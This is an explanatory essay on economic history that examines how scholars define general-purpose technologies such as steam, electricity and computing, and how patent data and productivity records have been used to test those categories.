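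Bekar and colleagues use the laser as their example. Astronomers, shops and hospitals use lasers, and many later developments would have been impossible without them, but they caused no upheaval in the economy as a whole. Bekar and colleagues explain that the laser fitted into the existing "facilitating structure", the book's term for the arrangements through which an economy puts technology to work, such as factories, firms and infrastructure. A shop could install a laser scanner at the till without moving to another town or rebuilding its premises, whereas steam power drew factories into cities.

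The argument for leaving out economy-wide effects is sound, but the laser is an awkward example. One of the six characteristics is that some of a technology's effects transform economic, social or political life, and Bekar and colleagues say they need clear cases of this before a technology qualifies. They could point to optical-fibre communication, which runs on laser light and carries most internet traffic, but the laser is not among the 24 technologies in the 2005 book. Their definition also leaves out only some economic effects, since it excludes national output and productivity but still counts changes in the structure of the economy.

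### Principles, enabling technologies and methods of inventing

Calculus helped engineers develop many technologies, but it is not on the list. Bekar and colleagues call it a general-purpose principle, meaning an idea that people use to develop technologies but that is not itself a method of making anything. The genetic code is another. Researchers could develop biotechnology from it only after they had found enzymes that cut DNA at a chosen sequence and ways to sort and join the fragments. The boundary between principles and technologies is less clear in other cases. The 2005 book counts mechanisation as a principle and the factory system as a technology, and Mokyr had doubts about both classifications.

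In a 2018 paper on the wireless industry, the management scholar David Teece described enabling technologies as junior general-purpose technologies. They keep improving and prompt complementary innovations in the industries that use them, but may have no measurable effect on the whole economy. By that standard the laser could be an enabling technology, although Bekar and colleagues would class it as a general-purpose technology. The category is useful for inventions that transform only a few industries, but anyone who uses it has to decide how much of the economy an invention must affect to count as general-purpose.

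An invention in the method of inventing changes how research is done. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1925 that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was "the invention of the method of invention", meaning the organised, professional effort to turn scientific ideas into products. Griliches later used nearly the same phrase for hybrid corn. Whitehead's example affected most industries, but hybrid corn mainly affected the breeding of one crop, so an invention of this kind need not be general-purpose.

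Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, illustrate the difference with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it was spreading, but once everyone had electric light the extra growth stopped. The dynamo had a longer effect because it led to a stream of other innovations. The microscope also had a lasting effect, by making researchers better at observing.

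In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a better general-purpose technology raises what a user earns from research, whereas a better method of inventing lowers the cost of that research. Both lead the user to do more research, so people confuse them. In the simple example with research costs of *T*²/2, a sector chooses *T* = *z*/2. Either doubling *z* or halving the cost of research to *T*²/4 doubles *T*. But a firm that does no research still gains from a better engine, whereas it gains from a better microscope only when somebody else's discovery reaches it.

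One technology can belong to both categories. Computers run payrolls and also analyse experiments, and the IMF (2025) thinks artificial intelligence probably belongs to both too.

### Field's objections

Alexander Field doubts that economic historians need the concept of a general purpose technology. He devotes a chapter to it in *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), a history of American growth around the Depression, and Bekar and colleagues quote the chapter's main objections. One is that a technology's importance does not depend on how general its uses are. The cotton gin had a single purpose but arguably had large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has general uses and made little difference.

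Bekar and colleagues reply that their theory allows other technologies to have effects as large as those of general-purpose ones. This is a fair defence, because the category was never meant to include every important invention. But if the cotton gin can matter as much as a general-purpose technology, being on the list is poor evidence of how much an invention contributed to growth. The case for the category then has to rest on how general-purpose technologies contribute, which is through the inventions of their users.

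### Are there really no close substitutes?

Bekar and colleagues require a general-purpose technology to have no close substitutes. They exclude the pen because a writer without a felt-tipped pen can use a ballpoint, and they exclude the screw by the same requirement.

However, many technologies on Bekar and colleagues' list have had substitutes. Cave and colleagues cite the competition between gas and electricity for the household market in the 1930s, when electricity's importance was already well established. American factory owners in 1870 could choose between steam and water power, and railways competed with canals. In Bekar and colleagues' own preferred growth model, a new general-purpose technology can replace an older one in the same class, which it could hardly do unless it could do much of the same work. They also criticise another model because its technologies never compete as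 electricity did with steam, and steam with waterwheels.

Their better version of the requirement is to imagine removing a technology completely and count what would disappear. Without electricity, semaphore and a fast postal service could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the computer or the electron microscope. The fact that gas cookers compete with electric ones therefore matters little. The felt-tipped pen still fails, since almost nothing would disappear with it. The screw does rather well, because nails, rivets and welding could replace many screws, but not the ones people need to undo or the long ones that move a lathe's cutting tool precisely.

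The result of the test also depends on the date. In the 1880s gas could light a street and steam could drive a factory, so people without electricity would have lost relatively little beyond the telegraph, the telephone and some electroplating. Electricity became hard to replace because people later invented so many things that needed it. The lack of substitutes therefore mostly reflects downstream inventions, which the other characteristics already cover. Cave and colleagues drop this requirement and keep the one about innovation in other industries, which is enough to exclude the pen. Neither approach gives a convincing reason to exclude the screw, and it may be simplest to accept that Mokyr was right about it.

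### Do steam, electricity and computing belong together?

Field also asks whether steam, electricity and computing "share enough similarities" for scholars to group their histories in one category. Bekar and colleagues answer that all three have the six characteristics, and that every theory ignores some differences. Economists, for example, find it useful to class firms as monopolies even when their internal workings are very different.

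The first half of that answer is partly circular, since scholars derived the characteristics from technologies such as these. The comparison with monopolies is better. Economists group monopolies together because they expect them to behave alike in ways that are not part of the definition, such as charging more than competing firms would. A theory of general-purpose technologies needs a similar regularity, beyond the downstream inventions that define the class, and does not yet have one.

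Jovanovic and Rousseau found that more firms entered and left the American stock market during the electricity and information technology eras than at other times, and that patents and trademarks were also more numerous. This suggests that general-purpose technologies share a pattern of turmoil among firms, but the evidence is limited to two eras in one country and excludes steam, the third of Field's examples. Agrawal and colleagues note that research has concentrated on what general-purpose technologies have in common, although each brings a distinct benefit. Steam was a new source of power, while the internet made communication easier. A forecaster who wants to know which firms will adopt a technology first may learn more from its distinct benefit than from the label "general-purpose".

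### The dynamo and the steam turbine

Field's remaining objection is that the steam turbine, rather than the dynamo, made commercial electric power possible. Other scholars had used the dynamo to represent electrification. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) call the dynamo a general-purpose technology and the basis of a new kind of factory that spread after the First World War. Bekar and colleagues avoid choosing between the two machines by treating electricity as a body of knowledge with many parts, and they acknowledge that their 2005 book appears to overemphasize the practical dynamo of 1867.

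The turbine mattered because it could produce the same power as the last big piston engines in power stations from a much smaller and lighter machine. Power companies could therefore keep expanding without filling their stations with ever larger engines. According to *Steam Revolution* (2024), a history of the turbine, the piston engines installed for New York's elevated railway in 1901 produced 12,000 horsepower each, and each weighed 720 tons with its alternator. The railway needed eight, and the city's new subway was expected to need eleven.

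But Field's wording is too strong. Edison's station in New York, which used piston engines, was selling electricity in 1882, two years before Charles Parsons built the first practical steam turbine, and the plant at Niagara used falling water. Commercial electric power was possible without the steam turbine, although it would have been more expensive and harder to expand. Some kind of generator was essential, because piston engines, steam turbines and falling water all produced electricity by turning one.

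## Testing the categories with patents

Scholars have compiled most lists of radical and general-purpose inventions by reading histories and debating them. Some economists have tried to replace part of that judgement with counts from patent records, which describe millions of inventions in a standard form. They have measured how widely later inventors draw on an invention, as evidence of whether it is general-purpose, and how far it departs from earlier patents, as evidence of whether it is radical.

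### The generality index

The usual measure of breadth is the generality index, which is high if later patents from many technical fields cite a patent and low if the citing patents come from only a few. Researchers find the share of citations, *s*, that comes from each field, square the shares, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1:

*G* = 1 − Σ*s*²

Suppose ten later patents cite a patent: four from chemistry, three from electronics, two from medicine and one from textiles. The squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the patent scores 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If all ten came from chemistry, it would score 0.

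Patents with few citations tend to score too low. A patent with two citations, for example, cannot score above 0.5, however varied its influence. In *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (GPTs are general-purpose technologies), Hall and Trajtenberg (2004) corrected for this by multiplying the score by *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of citations. The correction raises the score in the example from 0.70 to 0.78, and that of a patent with two citations from different fields from 0.5 to 1. The corrected score is right on average, but a score based on two citations still depends mostly on chance.

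The index also depends on how the patent office divides technology into classes, because it treats any two classes as equally far apart. The American system splits organic chemistry into a long series of classes that are essentially one large class, while some branches of physics have only one. A chemical patent can therefore score well without influencing anything outside chemistry.

### The most cited patents

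Hall and Trajtenberg selected the 780 most cited of nearly three million American patents from 1967 to 1999, allowing for the year of grant. These averaged 205 citations each, compared with fewer than seven for all patents. They then calculated the index in five ways, three based on technical fields and two on industries.

Chemicals did best overall. When the index was based on the industries likely to use each invention, ten of the twenty most general patents were chemical. Computing supplied no more than two of the top twenty in any version of the index, which fits poorly with the view that it was the general-purpose technology of the period.

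They therefore added two more requirements, so that a patent had to be in the top fifth of the 780 for its own generality, the generality of the patents that cited it, and the growth of patenting in its class over the next five years. Twenty patents passed on at least one version of the index, and 18 of them concerned information and communication technology. Seven of these were for software built from reusable "objects" or on-screen windows, and four were for commerce and communication over the internet. The other two patents were for a way of dissolving polymers, useful in papermaking and sewage treatment, and for surgical stitches that the body absorbs.

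Hall and Trajtenberg call this a qualified success, but the growth requirement probably explains much of it. Computing and data processing dominated the fastest-growing patent classes throughout the period, so a test that required growth was likely to favour them. Some of the growth also had little to do with technology, because from the mid-1980s semiconductor firms built up stocks of patents to fend off lawsuits and bargain over licences.

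The twenty patents do not mark where the technology began either. One of them, which Charles Freeny applied for in 1983, covers a system for copying information onto objects in a shop. Its later owner asserted it against Microsoft and Apple, although Freeny probably did not have internet commerce in mind. Hall and Trajtenberg regard such patents as signs that a general-purpose technology is spreading.

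### Electricity fails the test

The economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied similar measures to electricity in 2004 and concluded that it did not qualify as a general-purpose technology. They sorted patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s into electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions, then examined the citations these received from patents granted between 1976 and 2002. The electrical patents had lower generality scores and fewer citations each than the others, and their citations came sooner after the patent. But they rarely cited earlier patents, which Moser and Nicholas took as a sign of great novelty.

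The study's dates are a serious weakness, because it measures which inventions of the 1920s people still cited half a century later. Citations to older patents are very patchy. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent, for example, has no recorded citation before 1956 (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*).

Bekar and colleagues make the more basic objection that inventors who use electricity do not cite it in their patents. The inventors of the television, the electron microscope and the washing machine all depended on electric current, but they had no legal reason to cite a patent on generating it. Inventors have less need to cite a technology as it becomes more common. Some of its largest effects also never appear in patents. For example, many elements of the factory layouts that managers designed around electric motors had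 no patents.

*Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia, 2017) gives the example of a magnetic tape recorder that the electronics company Ampex patented in 1960. The patent's description is full of electrical terms, but the patent office filed it under computers and communications. The patent cites only others in that category and in mechanical engineering, so counting citations would show no link between the recorder and electricity.

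Bekar and colleagues also doubt how Moser and Nicholas sorted the patents. One of the most general patents in the sample was for an electric contact made from an alloy of silver and copper. Moser and Nicholas stressed the chemical discovery behind it, but Bekar and colleagues count the contact as electrical technology. Moser and Nicholas also left out computers and communications, two of the largest users of electricity, for lack of data.

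These objections explain why electricity's score was low, but not fully why it was lower than that of chemicals. Most users of chemicals do not cite the original discoveries either. The comparison is unfair only if citations understate the use of electricity more than the use of chemicals. This is plausible, because an inventor who uses a new compound often has to describe it in the patent, whereas one who uses electricity can plug the machine in. But nobody in this exchange measured the difference. *In defense of electricity as a General Purpose Technology* also disputes Moser and Nicholas's conclusion, but uses evidence on productivity.

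### Whether patents can count against a technology

Bekar and colleagues go further and argue that patent data can never show that a technology is not general-purpose. More generally, they hold that historians can seldom prove a technology does not belong on the list. They borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which a search could disprove the claim that a visible angel is in this room, but no search could disprove the claim that angels exist.

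The claim that electricity is general-purpose looks much more like the narrower one. It concerns a single technology and implies, among other things, that most of the economy uses it, which a researcher can check industry by industry. Bekar and colleagues also accept patents as evidence for general-purpose status, since patents give a minimum count of the inventions a technology made possible. If a high count makes that status more likely, a low count must make it less likely, at least slightly. They come close to conceding this in a footnote, where they call the case for a technology "dubious" if nobody can find evidence of all six of their characteristics.

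A low score should count for less the more often the method would miss a real general-purpose technology. Citations would miss electricity very often, so Bekar and colleagues are right to give Moser and Nicholas's result little weight, but their general rule is too strong. A low score from a measure that reliably detected a technology's users would be much harder to dismiss.

### Electricity passes another test

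Petralia tried to build such a measure from the patents of electricity's own time, searching American patents up to 1930 for evidence of growth, wide use, and combination with other technologies.

Electrical and electronic inventions grew from about 1 percent of patents in 1850 to almost 10 percent in 1930, faster than chemical or mechanical ones. To measure how widely they were used, Petralia searched the descriptions of all other patents for electrical vocabulary. It appeared in less than 5 percent of the non-electrical patent classes in 1850 and in more than 80 percent by the 1930s. For the third test, Petralia looked at patents that belong to several classes because they claim several kinds of invention. The Ampex recorder, for instance, is in one class for magnetic storage and another for processing video signals. By the early 1920s, electrical inventions shared patents with a wider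 range of outside classes than chemical or mechanical inventions did.

The vocabulary test addresses the problem of users who do not cite, but it has no comparison group. Words such as "shaft" and "lever" would probably also turn up in most patent classes. If one patent is enough for a class to count, the share of classes that count will also tend to rise as the number of patents grows. The third test is more convincing because it compares electricity with other technologies, and electricity started far behind them.

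Petralia also chose these measures after earlier ones had failed to identify electricity, the "most iconic" example, as a general-purpose technology. That makes the study a weak test of electricity's status, but it is a reasonable way to calibrate the measures. If scholars agree that electricity is general-purpose, a measure that cannot detect it is probably faulty. A stronger test would apply the same measures to technologies whose status is in doubt.

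Feldman and Yoon examined a less settled case, the method of cutting and recombining DNA that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed in the 1970s. They used patents to measure how widely the method spread and how much it complemented other technologies, and found that it had characteristics of a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues welcome the evidence but would apply the label to biotechnology as a whole, which includes this method. Working with patents encourages the narrower choice because a researcher has to start from particular documents.

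### Measuring a break by citations

A generality index doesn't measure novelty, because it uses only the later patents that cite an invention. *The NBER Patent Citation Data File* (Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 2001) applies the same formula to the earlier patents that an invention cites and presents the result as an "originality" index, together with the data that many later studies used. An invention scores high if it draws on many fields, which is only one way to break with the past.

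Park and Magee looked for breaks in the structure of a whole field's citations. Their preferred measure gives a high score to a patent that joins previously separate lines of work and whose knowledge persists in many later patents. They tested it on simulated citation networks, each containing one artificial breakthrough, and it ranked that breakthrough among the top three patents at least 96 percent of the time. But they had designed the breakthrough to have the same two features that earn a high score. Their test on real patents is more informative, and its result is encouraging, but it covered only one field, magnetic data storage. The measure gave high ranks to three patents on a sensor that earlier histories had identified as a breakthrough.

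All these methods rely on citations, which can be odd. In 2002 a five-year-old received a patent for a method of swinging on a swing, and by 2018 it had received 11 citations, some from patents on proteins that bind to DNA. Examiners had added many of these citations.

### Measuring a break by words

Kelly and colleagues compared the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010 instead of using citations. They assumed that an important patent resembles few of the patents before it and many of those after it.

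The method first gives each word in a patent a weight, which is higher if the word makes up a large share of the patent's text and if few earlier patents used it. "Alternating current" was a rare phrase in 1888, when Nikola Tesla patented an electric motor, so it counts heavily in comparisons between his patent and later ones. If the weights depended on how common the phrase is today, Tesla's patent would look ordinary because so many later patents used the same phrase.

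Kelly and colleagues then score the similarity of each pair of patents from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). A patent's importance is its total similarity to patents from the following ten years divided by its total similarity to those from the previous five. If the totals are 60 and 20, it scores 3. A patent in a busier field with totals of 300 and 200 would score only 1.5, because so much of its content was already familiar. They adjust for the average score in each year because language changes and old documents scan badly. They call the top tenth of patents breakthroughs.

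The researchers checked the results against about 250 famous patents from online lists. After the adjustment for year, the text method ranked the famous patents above 78 percent of all patents on average, compared with 75 percent when patents were ranked by citations. The text method did only slightly better, but it used just ten years of later patents, while the citation count used every year available. The list includes several radio patents and one each for the integrated circuit and the jet engine. The table shows the percentage of patents that each one outranked.

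| Patent | Granted | Text score | Text score, adjusted for year | Citations, adjusted for year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guglielmo Marconi, radio | 1897 | 83 | 87 | 88 |
| Lee de Forest, three-electrode vacuum tube | 1907 | 29 | 23 | 90 |
| Edwin Armstrong, wireless receiver | 1914 | 87 | 97 | 97 |
| Edwin Armstrong, FM radio | 1933 | 55 | 95 | 10 |
| Frank Whittle, jet engine | 1946 | 17 | 31 | 97 |
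| Robert Noyce, integrated circuit | 1961 | 95 | 98 | 100 |

Noyce's integrated circuit and both of Armstrong's inventions count as breakthroughs, and Marconi's patent falls just short. The list does not include Jack Kilby's patent on the integrated circuit. The jet engine scores poorly, even though many later patents cited Whittle's.

Whittle's low score has at least two possible explanations. His American patent came seven years after the first jet flight, so other inventors may already have been describing similar engines, which would make his look less novel. Alternatively, the patent may have resembled earlier ones on compressors and turbines, the familiar parts from which engineers built the jet engine. The score alone does not show whether it is low because the patent was late or because the technology was continuous with what came before.

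De Forest's tube could amplify weak signals and became central to radio, but it scores even lower than the jet engine after the adjustment. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their ten-year window may undervalue inventions whose influence took time to appear. The method also ranks some unlikely patents above important ones. Thomas Edison's 1910 patent for a helicopter that never flew outranks 98 percent of patents after the adjustment. The patent on xerography, the basis of the photocopier, outranks only 58 percent, although it has 738 citations. The method is therefore more useful for averaging over many patents than for judging a single one.

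Breakthroughs per head of population came in three waves: the 1870s, 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onwards. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) supports the second wave with a different measure. It found that the number of American patents listing radically new combinations of technologies began to rise sharply in the 1920s.

### The disruption index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed another way to measure a break, which is to ask whether later inventors stop citing the work that an invention built on. Their disruption index, or CD index, sorts later patents into three groups. *F* is the number that cite the invention but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the invention and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite only the references:

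CD = (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*)

Suppose that in the five years after a patent, six others cite it but none of its references, two cite both, and two cite only the references. The index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that all the later patents cite the invention without its references, and a score of −1 means that they all cite both.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to about 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported that both had become much less disruptive over time. If they are right, research has been moving towards incremental work.

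*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a patent, *B* and *R* must both be zero, so the patent gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A bug in plotting software had left 142,362 patents and 972,161 papers with this score out of the published charts, but they were still included in the averages. Most of these patents had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for a random sample of 100 patents without recorded references and found that 98 did cite earlier work.

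The average score can decline because faulty records became less common over time. Suppose the true average is always 0.05. If 20 patents in every 100 lack recorded references and score 1, the measured average is 0.24. If better record-keeping cuts that number to five, the average falls to about 0.10, although the inventions have not changed. Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each document made and received, and found almost the same decline.

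When they removed the suspect entries, the decline in papers almost vanished. The decline in patents became substantially smaller but did not disappear.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the decline holds even in their critics' own statistical model. They also objected that the critics' data contained three times as many works without references as theirs did. This objection matters mainly for papers, because Holst and colleagues had used Park and colleagues' original data to analyse patents. The reply also cites nearly 100 studies that found declining disruptiveness. Studies that use the same index on similar databases could share the same fault, so studies that use no citations, such as analyses of text and of how often new firms displace old ones, are more persuasive.

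After the reply, the two sides directly disagree about papers. For patents, both find some decline and disagree mostly about its size. Even a real decline in average disruptiveness would not by itself mean that there were fewer breakthroughs. If ten of 100 patents are highly disruptive in one year and ten of 1,000 are in another, the average will probably be lower in the second year, though the number of breakthroughs is the same.

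This may partly explain why the two main measures of a break disagree about recent decades. Kelly and colleagues find a wave of breakthroughs beginning in 1985, during the decline that Park and colleagues report. Kelly's team counts breakthroughs per person, and Americans were taking out many more patents per person by the end of the period. The team also warns that when patenting increases in a field such as software, the field's earlier patents can look influential merely because many similar ones follow.

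## Testing the categories with productivity records

Economists have also looked for the effects of general-purpose technologies in productivity records, which should reflect even unpatented improvements, such as a better factory layout. The clearest case is electricity in American manufacturing, where productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened. Other technologies on the usual lists had no such obvious effect on national growth.

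### Electric motors in American factories

American factories used few electric motors in 1900. Electricity supplied just over half of manufacturing's power in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to David and Wright.

One reason for the delay was the price of electricity, which fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, as power companies built large central stations and connected them over wider areas. Another was that manufacturers owned serviceable plants built for steam or water power, and scrapping them did not pay. Many compromised by adopting group drive, in which one motor turned a section of shafting that ran several machines. This required few changes to the building but kept much of the old layout.

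Only unit drive, with a motor for each machine, let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work. Firms that built new plants in the 1920s could also do without overhead shafts, so they put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. Factories also needed less equipment and building space per unit of output. The ratio of capital to output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. It tended to fall most where electrification had gone furthest.

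David and Wright borrow a comparison from the economist Arnold Harberger, who contrasted growth that rises everywhere, like dough with yeast in it, with growth that springs up in unrelated places, like mushrooms. Harberger found the mushroom pattern in the American economy of the 1970s and 1980s. The 1920s seem to fit the yeast pattern, because productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade.

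A common cause is therefore likely, but electricity was not the only candidate. Relative to other prices, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much of the surge electricity would have produced by itself.

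### The dynamo and the computer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This became known as the productivity paradox. The economic historian Paul David answered in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity. Twenty years after the light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article on David's work. Firms needed decades to replace their old plants and learn to organise new ones, and David suggested that computers might require a similar transition.

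Computers provided 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses obtained from their durable equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. Computers were therefore about as widespread in the economy of the late 1980s as electric power had been in factories at the start of the twentieth century.

David and Wright warn that the comparison was only a reason not to be disappointed yet, and did not show that a productivity surge would come, or when. Without a limit on how long the transition may last, the argument can be used to excuse any amount of slow growth.

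### Why some models predict a slump

David described a delay, but Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg went further in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1994), arguing that a general-purpose technology should at first reduce growth. In their model, each new general-purpose technology is of little use until firms have developed enough other inputs that work with it. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall during this first phase, then grow faster in the second.

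Suppose a much simplified economy has 100 workers who each make 10 units, for a total of 1,000. When a new general-purpose technology arrives, ten of them leave production to develop the inputs it needs. If statisticians do not count the unfinished designs as output, measured output drops to 900, or 9 per worker across all 100 workers. Once the inputs are ready, each of the 90 production workers can make 13 units. Output rises to 1,170, or 11.7 per worker, until the next general-purpose technology draws people away again.

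In Helpman and Trajtenberg's *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, industries adopt the technology one after another, which produces a series of cycles and then a period of sustained growth.

The slump depends on a large share of the economy's effort moving at the same time. Bekar and colleagues trace this to assumptions they consider false. One is that there is only one general-purpose technology at a time, so no other technology can be producing gains while the new one absorbs effort. Another is that everyone recognises the technology on arrival and can foresee its value over its whole life, so nobody waits to see whether it will work. But firms in 1950 did not know what computers would become, and they invested in them at different times.

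Some early models predict a fall in productivity and national output, while others predict a fall in real wages and output. They also disagree about whether the slump comes immediately after the technology arrives or later. Finding one of these patterns supports a particular model, but does not necessarily reveal anything about general-purpose technologies as a class.

### The productivity J-curve

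Productivity can also appear to slump when it is growing. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) trace this error to investments that a new technology requires but accountants rarely record, such as training and new ways of working. Suppose a firm's staff spend a year redesigning its procedures around a new computer system. Their wages count as an input, but the procedures do not count as output, so the firm looks less productive than it is. In later years the procedures help the firm sell more, but they do not count as an input, so it looks more productive than it is. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

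For one type of capital, such as computers, the error in the growth of total factor productivity is:

true growth − measured growth = (*λ*/*z* − 1) × (*zI*/*Y*) × (*g*<sub>I</sub> − *g*<sub>K</sub>)

Here *zI*/*Y* is measured investment in computers as a share of output, and *λ*/*z* is the total value, recorded or not, that comes with each dollar of that investment. The last bracket is the growth rate of investment minus the growth rate of the existing capital stock.

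Suppose firms spend 5 percent of output on computers, and each dollar comes with another dollar of unrecorded training and reorganisation, so that *λ*/*z* is 2. Early on, investment grows by 20 percent a year and the capital stock by 10 percent. Measured productivity growth is then too low by 1 × 0.05 × (0.20 − 0.10), or 0.5 percentage points a year. Later, investment growth slows to 2 percent while the stock still grows by 8 percent, and measured growth is too high by 0.3 points. When the two rates are equal, the error disappears, even if firms keep making unrecorded investments.

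The dip therefore requires unrecorded investment that is both large and growing quickly. Research and development probably causes little error today, because firms have invested in it steadily for decades, but software has a larger effect. After adjusting for these investments, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American total factor productivity 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official figures understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points over that period, so the upward part of the J had not yet begun by then.

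These numbers are based on share prices. When investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to unrecorded assets. In their simplest estimate, each dollar of accumulated research is associated with about $2.90 of market value. But investors also pay more for firms that face little competition, and they are sometimes too optimistic. The direction of the error is plausible, but these other influences on share prices make its size much less certain.

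### Electricity and information technology compared

Jovanovic and Rousseau looked for the pattern in more than a century of American data on output per hour worked. Growth was fast around 1870, in the heyday of steam, slowed as electrification began in the 1890s, and recovered after about 1915. It slowed again in the first decades after 1971, their starting date for information technology, and this slowdown was deeper. They concluded that electricity and information technology were "manifestations of the same force", and expected growth in the first half of the twenty-first century to be faster than in the 1950s and 1960s.

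Early results went against the forecast. Average annual growth in American output fell from 2.72 percent between 2000 and 2007 to 2.17 percent between 2010 and 2017, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

Dates also matter more here than in listing general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues call the period 1894–1930 "clearly arbitrary", but the starting date for information technology is a greater problem for explaining the slump. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's own account, productivity growth had begun to decline more than a decade before 1971, so the microprocessor, invented that year, cannot have caused the decline to begin. Starting the era with the mainframes of the early 1950s would avoid this difficulty, but then the slowdown would no longer come at the era's beginning.

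### Growth accounting for a single technology

A pattern in national growth may have many causes, so some economists instead calculate how much one technology contributed directly. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, did this for Britain with a method that other economists had developed for computers. A technology raises output per worker in two ways. Workers get more equipment that embodies it, which economists call capital deepening, and the industry that supplies the technology or its services becomes more efficient. The formula adds the two:

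contribution = *s* × *k* + *v* × *a*

The growth of the technology's capital per worker is *k*, and *s* is the share of national income that the owners of that capital receive. The growth of total factor productivity in the supplying industry is *a*, and *v* is that industry's output as a share of national output.

For British railways between 1850 and 1870, *s* was 2.1 percent, *k* was 5.9 percent a year, *v* was 4.0 percent and *a* was 3.5 percent a year. The two parts come to 0.12 and 0.14, so railways added 0.26 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Crafts made similar estimates for stationary engines and steamships and compared the total with the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's estimates for information technology in the United States.

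| Technology and period | From more capital per worker | From efficiency in supplying it | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Steam, 1800–30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Steam, 1830–50 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Steam, 1850–70 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Steam, 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Information technology, US, 1974–90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
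| Information technology, 1991–95 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Information technology, 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still supplied no more power to the British economy than water did. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, mainly because better boilers let engines run at high pressure and burn less coal. Steam's largest effect on growth therefore came roughly eighty years after Watt's engine, through a series of incremental innovations.

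Computers raised productivity sooner than steam had. They already accounted for half of the growth in American output per hour between 1974 and 1990, when Solow and others could not see their effect in the statistics. Crafts suggests that the real paradox may be that people expected so much of them.

Part of the difference comes from how statisticians measure prices. In the American figures, a faster computer at the same price counts as a price cut, which raises the measured amount of computing capital. Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.1 points to each part of the contribution. Without the adjustment, the total for 1974–90 would be about 0.5, not far above steam's peak, but the figures for the later 1990s would still be much higher.

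A more serious limitation is that the formula leaves out gains that a technology brings to its users without extra equipment. When a factory owner rearranges the floor around electric motors, the formula counts the gain as productivity growth in the rest of the economy, not as a contribution from electricity. Such gains are supposedly what distinguish a general-purpose technology from any other successful product. The omission is probably small for steam before 1850, because inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and Manchester and Birmingham had grown up around canals before the railways came. The omission could be larger after 1850, when the Corliss engine made bigger factories practical. Nobody had convincingly measured these gains for computers when Crafts wrote.

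### Fogel's social saving

Growth accounting measures only what happened, so it leaves out what people would have done without the technology. Robert Fogel considered that alternative in his study of American railways. He estimated their social saving, which is the extra cost of doing the same work without the technology, for example of moving the same freight by canal and wagon.

Crafts uses a version of this method to compare newer steam engines with older ones. At 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. British engines supplied about 9.66 million horsepower by 1910, so the same power would have cost £37.7 million more at the 1870 rate, a difference equal to 1.84 percent of national output. Spread over forty years, that gives the 0.05 percentage points a year that Crafts credits to greater efficiency in stationary engines.

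Fogel argued that only this efficiency gain should count. If nobody had built railways, investors would have put their money into something else and earned a normal return, so the capital part of the formula is not a gain from railways. The middle column of numbers in the table shows the efficiency gain alone. On this measure, steam's peak contribution falls from 0.41 to 0.21, and information technology's contribution in 1974–90 falls from 0.68 to 0.27. Crafts says that Fogel's position would change none of the main conclusions about steam. The conclusion about timing does hold, but the claim that steam always had a much smaller effect than computers becomes doubtful for the years before 1990.

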